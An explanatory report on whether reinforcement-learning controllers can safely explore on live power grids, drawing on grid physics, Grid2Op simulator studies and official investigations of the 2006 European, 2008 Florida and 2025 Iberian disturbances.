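In Detroit in 2003, frequency fell at 2 hertz per second. At that rate, a fall from the normal 60 hertz would take 0.35 seconds to reach 59.3 hertz, where automatic load shedding generally begins in North America, and 1.25 seconds to reach 57.5 hertz, where relays start to disconnect generators to protect them. That leaves automatic devices less than a second to disconnect enough customers to restore the balance between supply and demand. Around Cleveland they disconnected about 1,750 megawatts, which was not enough. On the Iberian grid in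 2025, frequency fell to 48 hertz, from a normal 50, within about three seconds, according to slides from EPRI (2025), an electricity industry research institute.

Even when load shedding works, it prevents a larger blackout by cutting off some customers, so a controller whose trial ended in load shedding would still have caused an outage.

### How long an operator has

Operators need minutes to carry out a remedy after they notice a problem. After a 1965 blackout, the reliability council for the north-eastern United States and eastern Canada required operators to be able to shed load manually within ten minutes. The North American policy in force in 2003 allowed operators up to 30 minutes to restore N-1 security after a failure.

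| Mechanism | Typical time | What can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| A line heats up and sags | Around 20 minutes at severe overload | An operator, if the alarms work |
| A relay responds to an overload as if to a short circuit | Up to about 2 seconds | Suitable relay settings, chosen beforehand |
| Voltage collapse | Seconds to tens of minutes | An operator in slow cases, automatic load shedding in fast ones |
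| Overvoltage disconnects generators in turn | Tens of seconds | Automatic voltage control |
| Loss of synchronism | Under a second to 30 seconds | Automatic controls, or separating the grid |
| Frequency decline in an island | A few seconds or less | Automatic load shedding |

A controller that acts every five minutes is no quicker than a person. The 2003 cascade ran for about seven minutes after Sammis-Star tripped, so the controller would have made only one or two decisions. Designers could add a faster program that closes the line again if a flow exceeds its limit. This might well prevent a trip caused by heat, but some relays operate in less than a tenth of a second. The program would also do nothing in the three-line example, because no flow exceeds its limit until a second line fails.

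Most disturbances never get this far. After Sammis-Star tripped, power swings died down quickly, and the grid remained stable for another three minutes. Disturbances weaken with distance, and grids with many high-voltage lines absorb them better. Most exploratory actions would therefore probably do no visible harm, but engineers cannot work out exactly which ones would. A grid model with 10,000 components has about 10¹² sequences of three failures. Checking them all at a thousand per second would take about 32 years. Large blackouts can involve tens or hundreds of events, as Baldick and colleagues note, so engineers check single failures thoroughly and only a selection of combinations.

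### Why closing the breaker does not restore the grid

If nothing else fails during the trial, the controller can close its line again, and the flows return to 270 megawatts each. But once the grid has split, the voltage waves on the two sides of the open breaker no longer match. Closing the breaker at the wrong moment sends a large current through it and puts a violent twisting force on nearby generators.

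Even a very fast reconnection can come too late. During the 2003 cascade, automatic equipment reconnected a line in Michigan less than a second after it tripped, but the voltages on its two sides were already 70° out of phase. When two equal voltages V differ in phase by δ, the voltage across the open contacts is 2V sin(δ/2), which is 1.15V at 70°. The line tripped again almost at once, though the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force found no evidence that the reconnection had damaged the local generators. In 2011, operators in the south-western United States could not restore the line that had tripped first, even though the original fault was gone. The New York State Reliability Council's *San Diego Blackout Presentation* (2023) lists this as a problem of phase angle difference.

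To reconnect two islands, operators first have to bring the islands' frequencies and voltages close together. If the frequencies differ by 0.1 hertz, the angle between the voltage waves goes through a full 360° every ten seconds. If operators accept an angle of up to 10° in either direction, the breaker has to close within a window of about half a second. They also have to know the state of both islands. Bialek's *Why has it happened again?* reports that after the European grid split into three in 2006, operators made several uncoordinated attempts that failed, and needed 38 minutes to reconnect everything.

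An island that has lost all power needs a black start. Most power stations need electricity from outside for their pumps, fans and control systems, so operators begin with the few that can start alone. They use these to energise lines to other stations, and then reconnect customers in blocks small enough for the running generators to supply. Each step can fail, because an energised line with little load raises the voltage and a block of customers that is too large lowers the frequency. Once several areas are running, operators have to synchronise them.

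After the Iberian blackout, the first black-start attempts failed and some lines tripped repeatedly, Power Peak Digest reported. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish transmission operator, reported that all its substations had power by 4:00 the next morning and that it had restored 99.95% of demand by 7:00, more than 18 hours after the collapse. The protection relays that spread a cascade also make this recovery possible, because they disconnect most generators before damage occurs. The grid therefore usually returns to service, but operators cannot undo the outage that customers have already been through.

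### Wear on breakers and tap changers

Even successful trials wear out equipment. A circuit breaker's moving parts wear as it operates, and the electric arc that forms when it interrupts a current erodes its contacts. A transformer's tap changer also wears because its contacts move while the transformer carries load. Both devices need an overhaul after a limited number of operations.

Suppose, for illustration, that a breaker can open and close 10,000 times and a tap changer can move 500,000 times. If a controller with ε = 0.1 spread its roughly 29 random actions a day evenly over ten breakers, each breaker would reach its limit in a little over nine years. An untrained policy that switched a breaker at every step would wear out all ten in less than a year. A tap changer that moved at every step would last nearly five years.

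Wear is a much weaker objection to online exploration than cascades are. Engineers can count the operations, set a daily limit and penalize each one in the reward, although a limit would leave the controller even fewer chances to try switching. They can also let the controller explore with devices that have no contacts to wear out, such as the inverters that connect solar panels and batteries to the grid.

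### Transmission lines and distribution feeders

A transmission grid is a mesh, so when a line opens, its power moves to the remaining lines. Most distribution feeders are radial, meaning that power enters at one end and branches out to customers. If a controller opens a switch on a radial feeder, everyone beyond it loses supply, but no parallel line has to take over the load, so the chain of overloads in the three-line example cannot start.

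A feeder is also easier to restore. The transmission grid still supplies voltage to it, so an operator can normally reconnect customers by closing the switch, without a black start. If generators beyond the switch have kept running, the operator must synchronise or stop them first. After a long interruption, demand can also be higher than before because heaters and refrigerators all start together. Even so, a feeder comes much closer than a transmission grid to the easy reset that trial and error requires.

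The greater danger on a feeder is often that customers stay connected at the wrong voltage. Suppose solar panels have raised the voltage at the far end to 1.03 times its nominal value, and the limit is 1.05. If a controller then raises the substation's tap changer by two steps of 1.25% each, the far end rises to about 1.056. If the company measures voltage only at the substation, the controller's reward may not reflect the violation. High voltage strains insulation and can make solar inverters disconnect, while low voltage can damage motors and make electronic equipment fail.

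Local mistakes can also add up. If a company trained one controller on 128 feeders at once, it might make the same mistake on all of them. If that mistake disconnected the feeders and each carried 5 megawatts, the grid would suddenly lose 640 megawatts of demand, similar to the 727 megawatts of generation that disconnected in one step of the Iberian collapse. The company could largely avoid this by letting the controller explore on only a few feeders at a time, though it would collect data more slowly.

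Lower-voltage networks are not always radial. Some lower-voltage lines run in parallel with the transmission grid, so when a transmission line opens, they pick up power and can overload in turn. NYSRC lists the effect of equipment below 100 kilovolts on the wider grid among the lessons of the 2011 blackout.

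## Simulator experiments: what exploring agents do when failure is free

Grid physics explains how a bad action can cause a blackout, and researchers can use a simulator to measure how often a learning controller would choose such an action.

### Grid2Op and its competitions

Many of these experiments use RTE's simulator, Grid2Op. At each five-minute step, the program updates demand and generation, applies any planned maintenance or random line failure, and carries out the controller's action. It then solves the power-flow equations to find the new loading of every line. If a line stays above its limit for about three steps, the program disconnects it. An episode ends early if part of the grid becomes isolated or if some customers' demand goes unmet. The test grids that van der Sar and colleagues list range from 5 to 118 substations.

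Grid2Op is also the basis of a series of competitions called Learning to Run a Power Network. The 2020 competition had two tracks. In the first, controllers ran a grid with 36 substations on which a simulated attacker disconnected lines every day at unpredictable times. In the second, they ran a grid with 118 substations and varying amounts of renewable generation. The organisers tested each entry on 24 previously unseen scenarios covering every month of the year.

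*Action Set Based Policy Optimization for Safe Power Grid Management* (Zhou, Zeng and colleagues, 2021) describes the controller that won both tracks. Its neural network picks 100 promising actions from a list, which has 66,918 topology actions in the first track. The controller then uses a Grid2Op function to forecast each action's effect one step ahead. It discards actions that break the rules and takes the remaining one that results in the lowest loading on the most heavily loaded line.

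This controller scored 59.26 in the first track, against 46.89 for the runner-up, and 25.53 in the second, against 24.66. The scores are rescaled total rewards, so 59.26 does not mean the grid survived 59% of the time.

Much of the winner's advantage came from the forecasts. When Zhou and colleagues cut the list of 100 actions to one, the controller had nothing to choose between and did only about as well as ordinary reinforcement learning. Policies trained with longer lists also did better than those trained with shorter ones, even when all of them got 100 forecasts per step.

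### Survival after training

*RL2Grid* measures a controller by its survival rate, the share of a simulated month that the grid keeps running. Marchesini and colleagues tested three standard algorithms, PPO, DQN and SAC, on the easiest tasks, which have 50 topology actions. They then added one of two rules based on operators' practice. One is the usual idle rule, with its 95% threshold. The other also returns the grid to its original arrangement once every line is back below that threshold.

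| Simulated grid | Worst algorithm without a rule | Best algorithm without a rule | Best algorithm with a rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 substations, planned maintenance | 7% | 74% | 99% |
| 36 substations, maintenance and random outages | 1% | 6% | 29% |
| 118 substations, maintenance | 6% | 15% | 19% |
| 118 substations, maintenance, random outages and batteries | 1% | 7% | 28% |

Without a rule, only PPO on the smallest grid kept the power on for most of the month. On the larger grids, even the best combination of algorithm and rule lasted about eight days on average. The researchers limited each run to 48 hours of computing, so some controllers might have improved with more training.

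Penalties for unsafe outcomes did not solve the problem. On the 14-substation grid, a version of PPO with rising penalties performed poorly and overloaded lines more severely than controllers trained without penalties.

These scores do not show whether the controllers harmed the grid or merely failed to save it. Comparing them with a controller that does nothing helps to show which. Marchesini, Boguslawski and colleagues (2026) make this comparison in *MARL2GRID-TR*, using a set of tasks where several controllers each run part of a grid. They tested the trained controllers on two years of data.

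| Controller | Topology actions, 14 substations | Redispatch and curtailment, 118 substations |
|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | 18% (about 5 days of 28) | 29% (about 2 days of 7) |
| Reconnecting lines whenever possible | not tested | 34% |
| QPLEX, several controllers | 4% | not tested |
| MASAC, several controllers | not tested | 25% |
| MAPPO, several controllers | 79% | 58% |
| PPO, one controller for the whole grid | 38% | 67% |

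QPLEX and MASAC did worse than doing nothing, so they must have caused failures themselves. On the smaller grid, the researchers also tested four versions with penalties for violations. Three survived 4% of the time or less, and the fourth survived 19%, barely more than doing nothing. These results are direct evidence that controllers can choose harmful actions even after training.

MAPPO kept the 14-substation grid running more than four times as long as doing nothing did, and PPO more than doubled survival in the redispatch task, although it needed about 10 million training steps. But MAPPO failed when the researchers gave it topology actions on the 118-substation grid. Actions that relieved lines in one controller's area often overloaded distant lines.

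### Failures during training

The damage a controller does while learning is what matters for online exploration, but it is hard to infer from the trained controller's score, and researchers rarely count it. *RL2Grid* and *MARL2GRID-TR* report their training results as curves of average survival, and Zhou and colleagues plot average reward. None of these curves shows how many times the grid collapsed.

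The averages in *RL2Grid* do, however, put a lower limit on how many episodes ended in a collapse. At the end of training on the 36-substation grid, the best algorithm without a rule had an average survival rate of 6%, or about 480 steps (40 hours) per episode. At most 6% of its episodes can have lasted the full month, or the average would be higher, so at least 94% ended in a collapse. If engineers could restore a real grid instantly after each collapse, it would collapse more than 200 times a year under this controller.

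The same calculation gives at least 31 collapses a year for the best combination on the same grid, which had 29% survival. Even PPO with the idle rule on the smallest grid, with 99% survival, would have at least one collapse about every eight years. Survival generally rises as a controller learns, so collapses were probably more frequent early in training.

*MARL2GRID-TR* supports this. Marchesini and colleagues found that early random topology actions often led to states from which the controllers could not recover, partly because a disconnected line cannot be reconnected right away. During training on the 14-substation grid, the QPLEX algorithm could not keep the power on for more than a few dozen steps, or a few hours of simulated time.

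Zhou and colleagues trained the winning controller of 2020 on far more episodes, in about a hundred rounds of 10,000 each. It explored by adding random noise to the numbers inside its neural network and running each altered version for an episode. At one week each, a million episodes would cover about 19,000 years of grid time, less the time lost to early collapses. The forecasts removed many bad actions both during and after training, but Zhou and colleagues do not report how many episodes ended in failure.

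Most individual actions are less dangerous than you might conclude from these figures. *RL2Grid* ran topology actions at random to rank them, and most had high survival rates. A single random action by an exploring controller therefore usually doesn't cause a failure. The danger comes from the occasional bad action, from combinations of actions, and from a line failure that happens while the grid is in an unusual arrangement.

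### A safety check before each action

If engineers can forecast which actions are unsafe, a program can block them before they reach the grid. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) tests this idea in Grid2Op. A learned policy proposes an action, and a separate program, the "shield", simulates it one step ahead. If the simulation shows any line above 98% of its limit, the shield blocks the action and the controller does nothing instead. In the tests, the controller could only disconnect a single line or do nothing.

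Episodes on the 14-substation grid lasted at most 200 steps, or nearly 17 hours:

| Controller | Average steps survived, normal conditions | Average steps survived, after a forced line outage |
|---|---|---|
| Random actions with the shield | 102 | not reported |
| PPO alone | 164 | 50 |
| PPO with the shield | 188 | 158 |
| Two-level policy with the shield | not reported | 200 |

The random controller is the most relevant here because an untrained controller acts much like it. Even with every action checked, it kept the grid running for only eight and a half hours on average. The check covers only one action and one step, so successive line openings can each pass it and together leave the grid too weak.

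In the outage tests with PPO and the shield, the highest line loading in an episode still averaged 114% of the limit. This result does not support Malik's description of the shield as enforcing safety whatever the quality of the policy. A likely reason for the overloads is that the shield can only block actions, which does not relieve a line that an outage has already overloaded.

The shield protects against an action that would overload a line within the next five minutes, but it does not check N-1 security. It also relies on the forecast being accurate, and in these tests the forecast came from the same simulator that represented the grid. Malik acknowledges that a real deployment would need a fast and reliable substitute for this forecast.

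Malik also tried the controllers on a larger grid, but PPO without a shield survived all 200 steps there, so the shield had no failures to prevent. The study gives inconsistent figures for the size of this grid and still contains an instruction to replace its charts, so its numbers may be unreliable.

### Projecting actions onto feasible ones

Another approach corrects the controller's actions during training. In *Real-Time Defense Against Coordinated Cyber-Physical Attacks*, Mazaheri Khamaneh, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a controller to operate batteries after an attacker has cut the output of up to four generators. Their program replaces each exploratory action with the closest one that satisfies all the limits on voltages, lines and batteries, a step called projection.

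The controller does not simply carry out the projected action. It carries out a blend:

action taken = β × exploratory action + (1 − β) × projected action

The weight β starts at 0 and rises steadily to 1 over the first 100,000 training steps. Suppose a battery can safely discharge at 40 megawatts and the controller proposes 60. At the start, the projection reduces this to 40. By step 25,000, β is 0.25 and the battery discharges at 45 megawatts, which exceeds the limit. At step 50,000 it discharges at 50, and from step 100,000 it discharges at the full 60.

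Mazaheri Khamaneh and colleagues write that their method ensures safety throughout training, but the projection had no effect in the second half of the 200,000 training steps. They expect the controller to have learned the limits by then, because a separate part of the method penalises violations. It may well have, but they do not report how many violations occurred during training.

The finished controller, which works without projection, broke no limits in 500 test scenarios and took 0.21 milliseconds per decision. If the scenarios were independent, this result is still compatible with a true violation rate of up to about 0.6%.

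An operator who wanted protection throughout could keep β at 0 and solve the projection problem before every action. The controller would then stay within every limit in the model, as long as some action satisfied them all. The projection requires an accurate power-flow model, including the impedance of each line and the current state of the grid. The researchers used standard test grids with 30 and 57 buses, where the model was correct by construction.

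### Tests on the New England model

In *Implementing Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Grid Voltage Control in Real-World Power Systems*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used a model of a real transmission grid. Several of them work for ISO New England, which operates the grid in six north-eastern US states. Despite the title, they ran all the tests in simulation.

The operator's "node-breaker" model includes the individual breakers inside substations. It has about 21,000 buses, 24,000 branches and 19,000 breakers. The researchers merged buses connected only by breakers, which left about 1,200 buses and 3,400 branches. They also used two smaller test systems, with 14 and 200 buses.

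The controller had to return voltages to between 0.95 and 1.05 times their nominal value. It received a large penalty if any voltage went below 0.8 or above 1.2 times nominal, or if the power-flow calculation failed to find a solution.

The researchers first trained controllers on models of the two smaller systems that had deliberate errors in the impedances, then tested them on the correct models. The errors ranged from 8% on one line to random errors of up to 20% in either direction on every line. Each experiment used 10,000 episodes for training and 5,000 for testing. The controllers still corrected the voltages, usually in one step, but the errors made it harder for them to reduce power losses.

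For the New England model, Shi and colleagues trained a controller on 20 selected outages of one or two elements. In 5,000 test scenarios covering ten new outages, it corrected the voltage violations in a single step every time. This suggests that a controller trained entirely in simulation can handle outages it has never seen, so an operator might not need online exploration for voltage control.

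But the New England tests used the same model for training and testing. The researchers added no impedance errors to it, so the tests cannot show how the controller would perform if the model differed from the actual grid. They also chose all 30 outages themselves. In some training cases, the line outage removed the voltage violation before the controller acted.

The voltage task is also much easier than running a grid for a month. The controller has to fix one problem within a few steps, and then the episode ends, whereas a topology controller has to deal with the effects of its actions for thousands of steps.

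In another experiment, on the 200-bus system, the controller moved all 17 transformer tap changers in 2,605 of 10,000 test cases when nothing in the reward discouraged unnecessary movements. It moved fewer when the researchers rewarded it for leaving equipment alone.

### What the simulators leave out

**Relay settings.** In Grid2Op, a line at 110% of its limit has about 15 minutes before it disconnects, so the controller gets two or three chances to correct a mistake. On a real grid, a relay may disconnect a severely overloaded line within seconds, as happened on the Sammis-Star line. Controllers in the simulator also never encounter a relay with a hidden defect.

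**Fast dynamics.** Grid2Op calculates a steady state for each step and assumes the grid gets safely from one to the next. Marchesini and colleagues note in *MARL2GRID-TR* that Grid2Op omits fast transients and the detailed behaviour of inverters and protection. The events that led to the Iberian grid's separation from France took 24 seconds, less than a tenth of one Grid2Op step.

Malik's controllers received the complete state of the grid, whereas a real controller would receive measurements and estimates, some of them wrong or late. Malik's shield allows a forecast loading of 98%, so if the forecast were 3% too low, it could let through an action that loads a line to about 101%. Shi and colleagues tested the effect of errors in the training model but do not describe any tests with faulty measurements.

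A switching action can overload a neighbouring operator's line, and the controller may have no measurements from that line. The survival rates above reflect only what happens inside the simulated network.

Marchesini and colleagues point out in *RL2Grid* that operators do everything they can to keep lines from overheating, whereas Grid2Op disconnects a line after a sustained overload. On a real grid, an operator might reverse a bad action or order redispatch before the line trips.

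Grid2Op also lets a controller connect any element to either busbar of a substation, which many real substations do not allow. *RL2Grid* and *MARL2GRID-TR* lack an explicit test of N-1 security, so a high survival rate does not show that a controller kept the grid N-1 secure.

### Why simulated collapses do not give a blackout rate

The simulators omit relays and fast dynamics, so they miss failures that would occur on a real grid. But they also omit operators, who could stop small problems from growing into collapses, so they produce other failures that a real grid might avoid. Nobody can tell from the simulations alone which effect is larger.

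The word "collapse" also covers events of very different severity. A Grid2Op episode ends whether a single substation becomes isolated or the whole grid goes dark. On a real grid, isolating one substation would cause only a local outage. The figure of more than 200 collapses a year therefore counts ended episodes, an unknown share of which would have been minor on a real grid.

The test grids are also unusually hard to run. The 14-substation grid in *MARL2GRID-TR* lasted only about five days on average with a controller that did nothing. Some failures in any learning run would therefore have happened whatever the controller did. The fairest measure of the harm from exploration is the difference in failures between a learning controller and one that does nothing in the same scenarios. To calculate it, researchers would need to publish the failures that occur during training.

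These experiments are good evidence that exploring controllers choose bad actions, often many times, before they learn to avoid them. To estimate how often this would black out a real grid, an operator would have to add to the simulation its own relay settings, its neighbours' networks and its control room's likely responses, then check whether the simulation reproduces past disturbances.

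## Incident records: untested actions on live grids

Simulations do not establish how much damage a bad action would do on a real grid. The closest evidence comes from official investigations of disturbances in which people changed a live grid without adequate checks. Most of these people were trying to fix a problem or finish a job, not to learn as an exploring controller would, but they also acted without knowing what the effect would be.

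### Northern Germany, 4 November 2006

In September 2006 a shipyard asked E.ON Netz, a German transmission operator, to switch off a 380-kilovolt line between Conneforde and Diele while a ship travelled down the river Ems to the North Sea. E.ON Netz had done this several times before. According to the *Final Report* of the investigation by UCTE, the association of continental European transmission operators, E.ON Netz calculated that its grid would stay N-1 secure. Two neighbouring operators, RWE TSO and TenneT, confirmed that their own grids would be heavily loaded but secure.

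The shipyard then asked to bring the switching forward by three hours, to 22:00 on 4 November. E.ON Netz provisionally agreed, but did not tell its neighbours until 19:00 that day. The operators had reduced the amount of power that traders could send from Germany to the Netherlands at the original time, but it was now too late to make the same reduction for the new time.

E.ON Netz opened the line's two circuits at 21:38 and 21:39. Its staff had just calculated the power flows and found that they broke no limits, but they relied on experience to judge whether the grid would still be N-1 secure without the line. UCTE's later calculations showed that it was not. The loss of either of two other lines would have overloaded a third, between Landesbergen and Wehrendorf, and that third line's relay would have disconnected it immediately.

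Neither of those two lines failed, and nothing tripped for 31 minutes, so a controller could have learned that opening the line was safe, as in the three-line example. It would have had some warning, though, because alarms about high flows reached E.ON Netz's control room within about a minute.

RWE TSO ran an N-1 calculation just before the switching and found its own grid secure. The calculation left out failures in E.ON Netz's grid, and European rules at the time did not define how much of a neighbour's grid an operator had to include. A check before each exploratory action could miss a danger in the same way if its model covered only the operator's own grid.

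### Two relay settings on one line

The Landesbergen-Wehrendorf line connected the two companies' grids, and each company had set the protection at its own end.

| Current on the line | Landesbergen end (E.ON Netz) | Wehrendorf end (RWE TSO) |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous thermal limit | 2,000 A | 2,000 A |
| Alarm | 1,000 A and 2,000 A | 1,795 A |
| Highest accepted value | 2,550 A, for up to one hour | 1,995 A |
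| Relay disconnects the line | 3,000 A | 2,100 A |

Either relay can disconnect the line, so the lower setting limits how much current the line can carry. The relay at Wehrendorf would open the line at 2,100 amperes, but an operator who knew only the Landesbergen settings would have believed that the line could carry 2,550 amperes for an hour.

E.ON Netz said its dispatchers had not known the settings at Wehrendorf. RWE TSO said it had shared them, most recently in September 2003, and it mentioned them again by telephone that evening. UCTE did not audit either company and relied on what they reported.

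Shortly after 22:05 the current on the line passed RWE TSO's alarm level, and at 22:08 RWE TSO called to ask for urgent action. Redispatch would have taken at least 15 minutes, so E.ON Netz's staff decided to couple the two busbars at the Landesbergen substation, which normally ran separately. They estimated from experience that this would reduce the current by about 80 amperes. They did not run a power-flow calculation or consult RWE TSO.

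Operators closed the coupler at 22:10:11. UCTE's later simulation showed that this raised the current by 67 amperes. Two seconds after the coupling, the relay at Wehrendorf disconnected the line.

If the simulated figure is right, the line must already have been carrying about 2,030 amperes, only about 70 below the setting at Wehrendorf. Against the setting at Landesbergen, the margin would have looked like about 970 amperes, and with that much room a misjudged change of 67 amperes would hardly have mattered.

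Other lines overloaded and tripped in turn. By 22:10:28, 17 seconds after the coupling, the grid had split into three. The western part, from Portugal to Croatia, had lost imports of about 8,900 megawatts, and its frequency fell to about 49 hertz within eight seconds. Power stations and wind farms with a combined output of 10,900 megawatts also disconnected in the west, many of them because the frequency had dropped. To stop the fall, automatic devices and operators cut off about 17,000 megawatts of demand, nearly twice the lost imports. More than 15 million households lost power. The north-eastern part had a surplus, which pushed its frequency up to about 51.4 hertz.

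UCTE wrote that the coupling, though a wrong guess, "cannot be considered as a cause" of the disturbance that blacked out 15 million homes, because the grid was already insecure. The flow on the line had been rising for eight minutes, and a small further increase would have tripped it anyway. Opening the Conneforde-Diele line is the better parallel to an exploratory action, because it removed the grid's margin without immediate harm and the outage came half an hour later.

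The same action had also gone well before. On 4 November, however, several other lines were out for maintenance, and construction work had blocked one of the usual paths from east to west. A controller that had learned from the earlier occasions would have needed to recognise these differences.

### Eight attempts to reconnect the grid

Operators also learned by trial and error that night while reconnecting the western and north-eastern parts. They closed a line between the two at 22:34:57, and it tripped because of strong power swings. Four more attempts in the next six minutes ended the same way.

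E.ON Netz concluded from these failures that a single circuit could not hold the two parts together for long enough, and that it had been too slow to close a second. It began closing circuits in quicker succession. The sixth attempt held for about four seconds before two transformers and another line tripped, which moved the boundary between the parts eastward. The seventh held for about three seconds. The eighth, at 22:47:23, succeeded on a shorter line closer to power stations in the west, and within six minutes the operators had thirteen lines in service across the boundary.

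In this case, exploration on a live grid worked. The operators could not predict whether each attempt to reconnect the grid would hold, but they changed their method after the failures and succeeded in under 13 minutes. UCTE criticised the lack of coordination but judged that only this decentralised approach could have worked so quickly. More coordination would have taken longer, and the overloaded north-eastern part might have split again in the meantime.

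However, the conditions were unusual. Waiting was also dangerous, so the operators had good reason to risk a failed attempt. In Germany, they also used devices that closed a breaker only if the two sides were within 0.5 hertz, 15 kilovolts and 10 degrees of each other. On a normal evening, a failed trial would put much more at risk.

### Florida, 26 February 2008

In Florida, an engineer was testing a switch at the Flagami substation in Miami to find out what was wrong with it. The switch connected a reactor to the grid. On 23 and 24 February, a dispatcher had tried to disconnect the reactor by opening the switch, and each time a relay had tripped a circuit breaker instead. Florida Power and Light (FPL), the utility that owned the substation, marked the switch for emergency use only and sent the engineer to examine it.

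FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2009) records the facts that the company and the investigators agreed on. The engineer disabled both the primary protection and the backup that acts if a breaker fails, and the equipment stayed live without either for about 37 minutes. He told the dispatcher about the first change, but the dispatcher later said he had not understood that any protection was off. The engineer did not mention the second change, and the operator in charge of the whole system knew of neither.

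Before the test, the engineer checked the switch's insulating gas gauge, as company policy required. The gauge showed that gas was present, but it was broken. A rod inside the switch had also failed, and the metal contacts had fused together. When the dispatcher opened the switch at the engineer's request, an electric arc burned for 17 to 19 seconds. The arc spread to the neighbouring switch and caused a short circuit on all three phases.

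With both levels of local protection off, relays elsewhere had to disconnect the fault, which took about 1.7 seconds. By then the disturbance had spread across the lower two-thirds of the state. The grid lost 22 transmission lines, 4,300 megawatts of generation and 3,650 megawatts of demand. About 950,000 customer accounts lost power, roughly 8% of those in Florida. FPL and other utilities restored 56% of the affected firm customers within an hour and all of them within three hours.

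FPL agreed to a civil penalty of $25 million. It paid $10 million to the US Treasury and $10 million to NERC, and it could spend the remaining $5 million on approved reliability improvements beyond its existing obligations. Investigators alleged violations in seven groups of reliability standards. FPL did not admit to any violation, and the settlement contains no denial.

The penalty is a poor guide to what a single untested action would cost an operator, because the allegations also covered matters such as training and emergency procedures. Two of FERC's commissioners supported the settlement but complained that the order did not identify which standards the company had allegedly broken or explain how the facts applied to them.

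The Florida Reliability Coordinating Council, which was responsible for coordinating reliability across the state, paid a separate penalty of $350,000 and neither admitted nor denied violations. One allegation was that its operator had let the grid run "in an unknown state" because nobody had told him about the disabled protection. FERC staff concluded in the *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2010) that the same staffing and communication failures could have done more harm under different grid conditions.

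The engineer's test fits the definition of exploration fairly well, since he could not predict how the switch would behave and wanted to find out. But the attempts of 23 and 24 February suggest that the test alone was not the main danger. With the protection in service, a relay tripped one breaker and customers kept their supply. The fault inside the switch may have been less advanced on those days, so the comparison is not exact, but it supports the view that exploration is much less dangerous when the controller cannot disable protection.

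### Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025

In the half hour before the Iberian blackout, operators acted to stop two oscillations, in which power and voltage swung back and forth across the grid. According to Modern Power Systems, they reduced exports from Spain to France, connected more lines in southern Spain, and changed how the direct-current link between the two countries operated.

ENTSO-E reported that these steps damped the oscillations and "naturally" raised the voltage, which was still within the operational range. Reducing exports raised the voltage because it left the transmission lines more lightly loaded. Operators had also disconnected some reactors when voltage dipped during the oscillations, and by 12:32 only about 58% of Spain's reactor capacity was in use.

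Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* gives the sequence of events from the expert panel's 472-page report:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03 to 12:08 | First oscillation, at 0.63 hertz |
| 12:19 to 12:22 | Second oscillation, at 0.2 hertz |
| 12:32:00 | Voltage begins to rise at many points in Spain |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips, disconnecting 355 MW of generation |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnect, removing 727 MW |
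| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in several regions disconnect, removing 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to lose synchronism with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France open |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France disconnects |
| 18:36 | A line from Spain brings the European frequency back to Portugal |
| 00:22 on 29 April | Portugal's grid is fully restored |
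| About 04:00 on 29 April | Spain's transmission grid is fully restored |

The whole collapse took less than 90 seconds, whereas restoration took almost 12 hours in Portugal and more than 15 in Spain.

The damping steps contributed to the blackout but did not cause it alone. After them, the voltage settled below 420 kilovolts, the usual European upper limit for a 400-kilovolt grid. It began to rise again at 12:32 for other reasons, including a drop of about 500 megawatts in the output of large renewable plants, which then absorbed less reactive power. Some plants also disconnected at a lower voltage than the rules allowed. The panel found that no single factor would have been enough to cause the blackout.

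These events are weak evidence about untested actions, because the operators were following a protocol that the French and Spanish companies had agreed in advance. They are better evidence of a problem with rewards. A controller rewarded for reducing oscillations would have scored well at 12:22, even though its actions had also raised the voltage. The collapse began about ten minutes later, after many other changes on the grid, and the controller would have had only this one example to estimate how much its actions had contributed.

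The 49 members of the expert panel investigated the same question for more than ten months, with far more information, and still could not explain some of the disconnections. WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025’* (2026) quotes the panel as saying that some plant owners had no recordings of the fault. The exact order of many events was also uncertain because some of the data lacked sufficiently accurate time stamps.

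### Human operators and learning controllers

An untrained controller that explores at random would probably choose worse actions than E.ON Netz's staff did, because it selects actions without regard to their likely effect. The staff knew their grid and chose an action they expected to help, but it had the opposite effect.

On the other hand, a computer could easily avoid some of the human errors. E.ON Netz's staff had about two minutes between the telephone call and the coupling, and UCTE blamed the rush for their failure to consult RWE TSO. In that time, a program could have run a power-flow calculation and rejected the coupling, provided it had a good model of the region that included the neighbouring grid and the relay setting at Wehrendorf.

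Communication was another weakness in both Germany and Florida. A controller that reads the state of every switch and relay directly does not need an engineer and a dispatcher to understand each other on the telephone, but it is still limited by the data it receives. In Florida, the operator's monitoring equipment gave no alert when the engineer disabled the protection, so a controller connected to the same equipment would not have detected this either.

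Designers can also deny a controller some of the powers that people have. A controller doesn't need to switch off protection, and without that ability it could not repeat the most dangerous step in Florida. Preventing a repeat of the German case is harder, because opening lines and coupling busbars are the topology actions that researchers want controllers to use.

The usual rule that keeps a controller idle until a line reaches 95% of its limit would not have helped in Germany either. For the Landesbergen-Wehrendorf line, 95% of the thermal limit is 1,900 amperes. If the line was carrying about 2,030 amperes just before the coupling, the rule would already have activated the controller. Under this rule, a controller explores mainly when the grid is under stress, when a wrong action is more likely to start a cascade. Designers could forbid exploration in such conditions, but the controller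 would then get no practice in the situations they built it for.

### Why incident records do not give a frequency

Investigators study an action only after something has gone wrong, so there is no report when an operator opens a line without a calculation and nothing happens. The three investigations therefore show how severe the consequences can be, but not how often an untested action leads to an outage.

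UCTE's investigation does not establish how risky unchecked switching actions of this kind are, because it did not count the ones that went well. One cascade in the decade before 2006 would mean a risk of 1 in 100 per action if operators across Europe took 100 such actions in that time, but 1 in 100,000 if they took 100,000.

The number appears to have been large. UCTE found that E.ON Netz, unlike most European operators, did not run N-1 calculations at regular intervals and had no automatic tool for them in its control room. Its staff had therefore probably switched many lines without an up-to-date calculation and without bringing down the grid. This suggests that the risk per action was low, at least when experienced people chose the actions.

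European operators grade incidents on a common scale, and ENTSO-E's expert panels investigate only those in the two highest classes. Small outages get less attention, so the investigated cases are also more severe than a typical failure.

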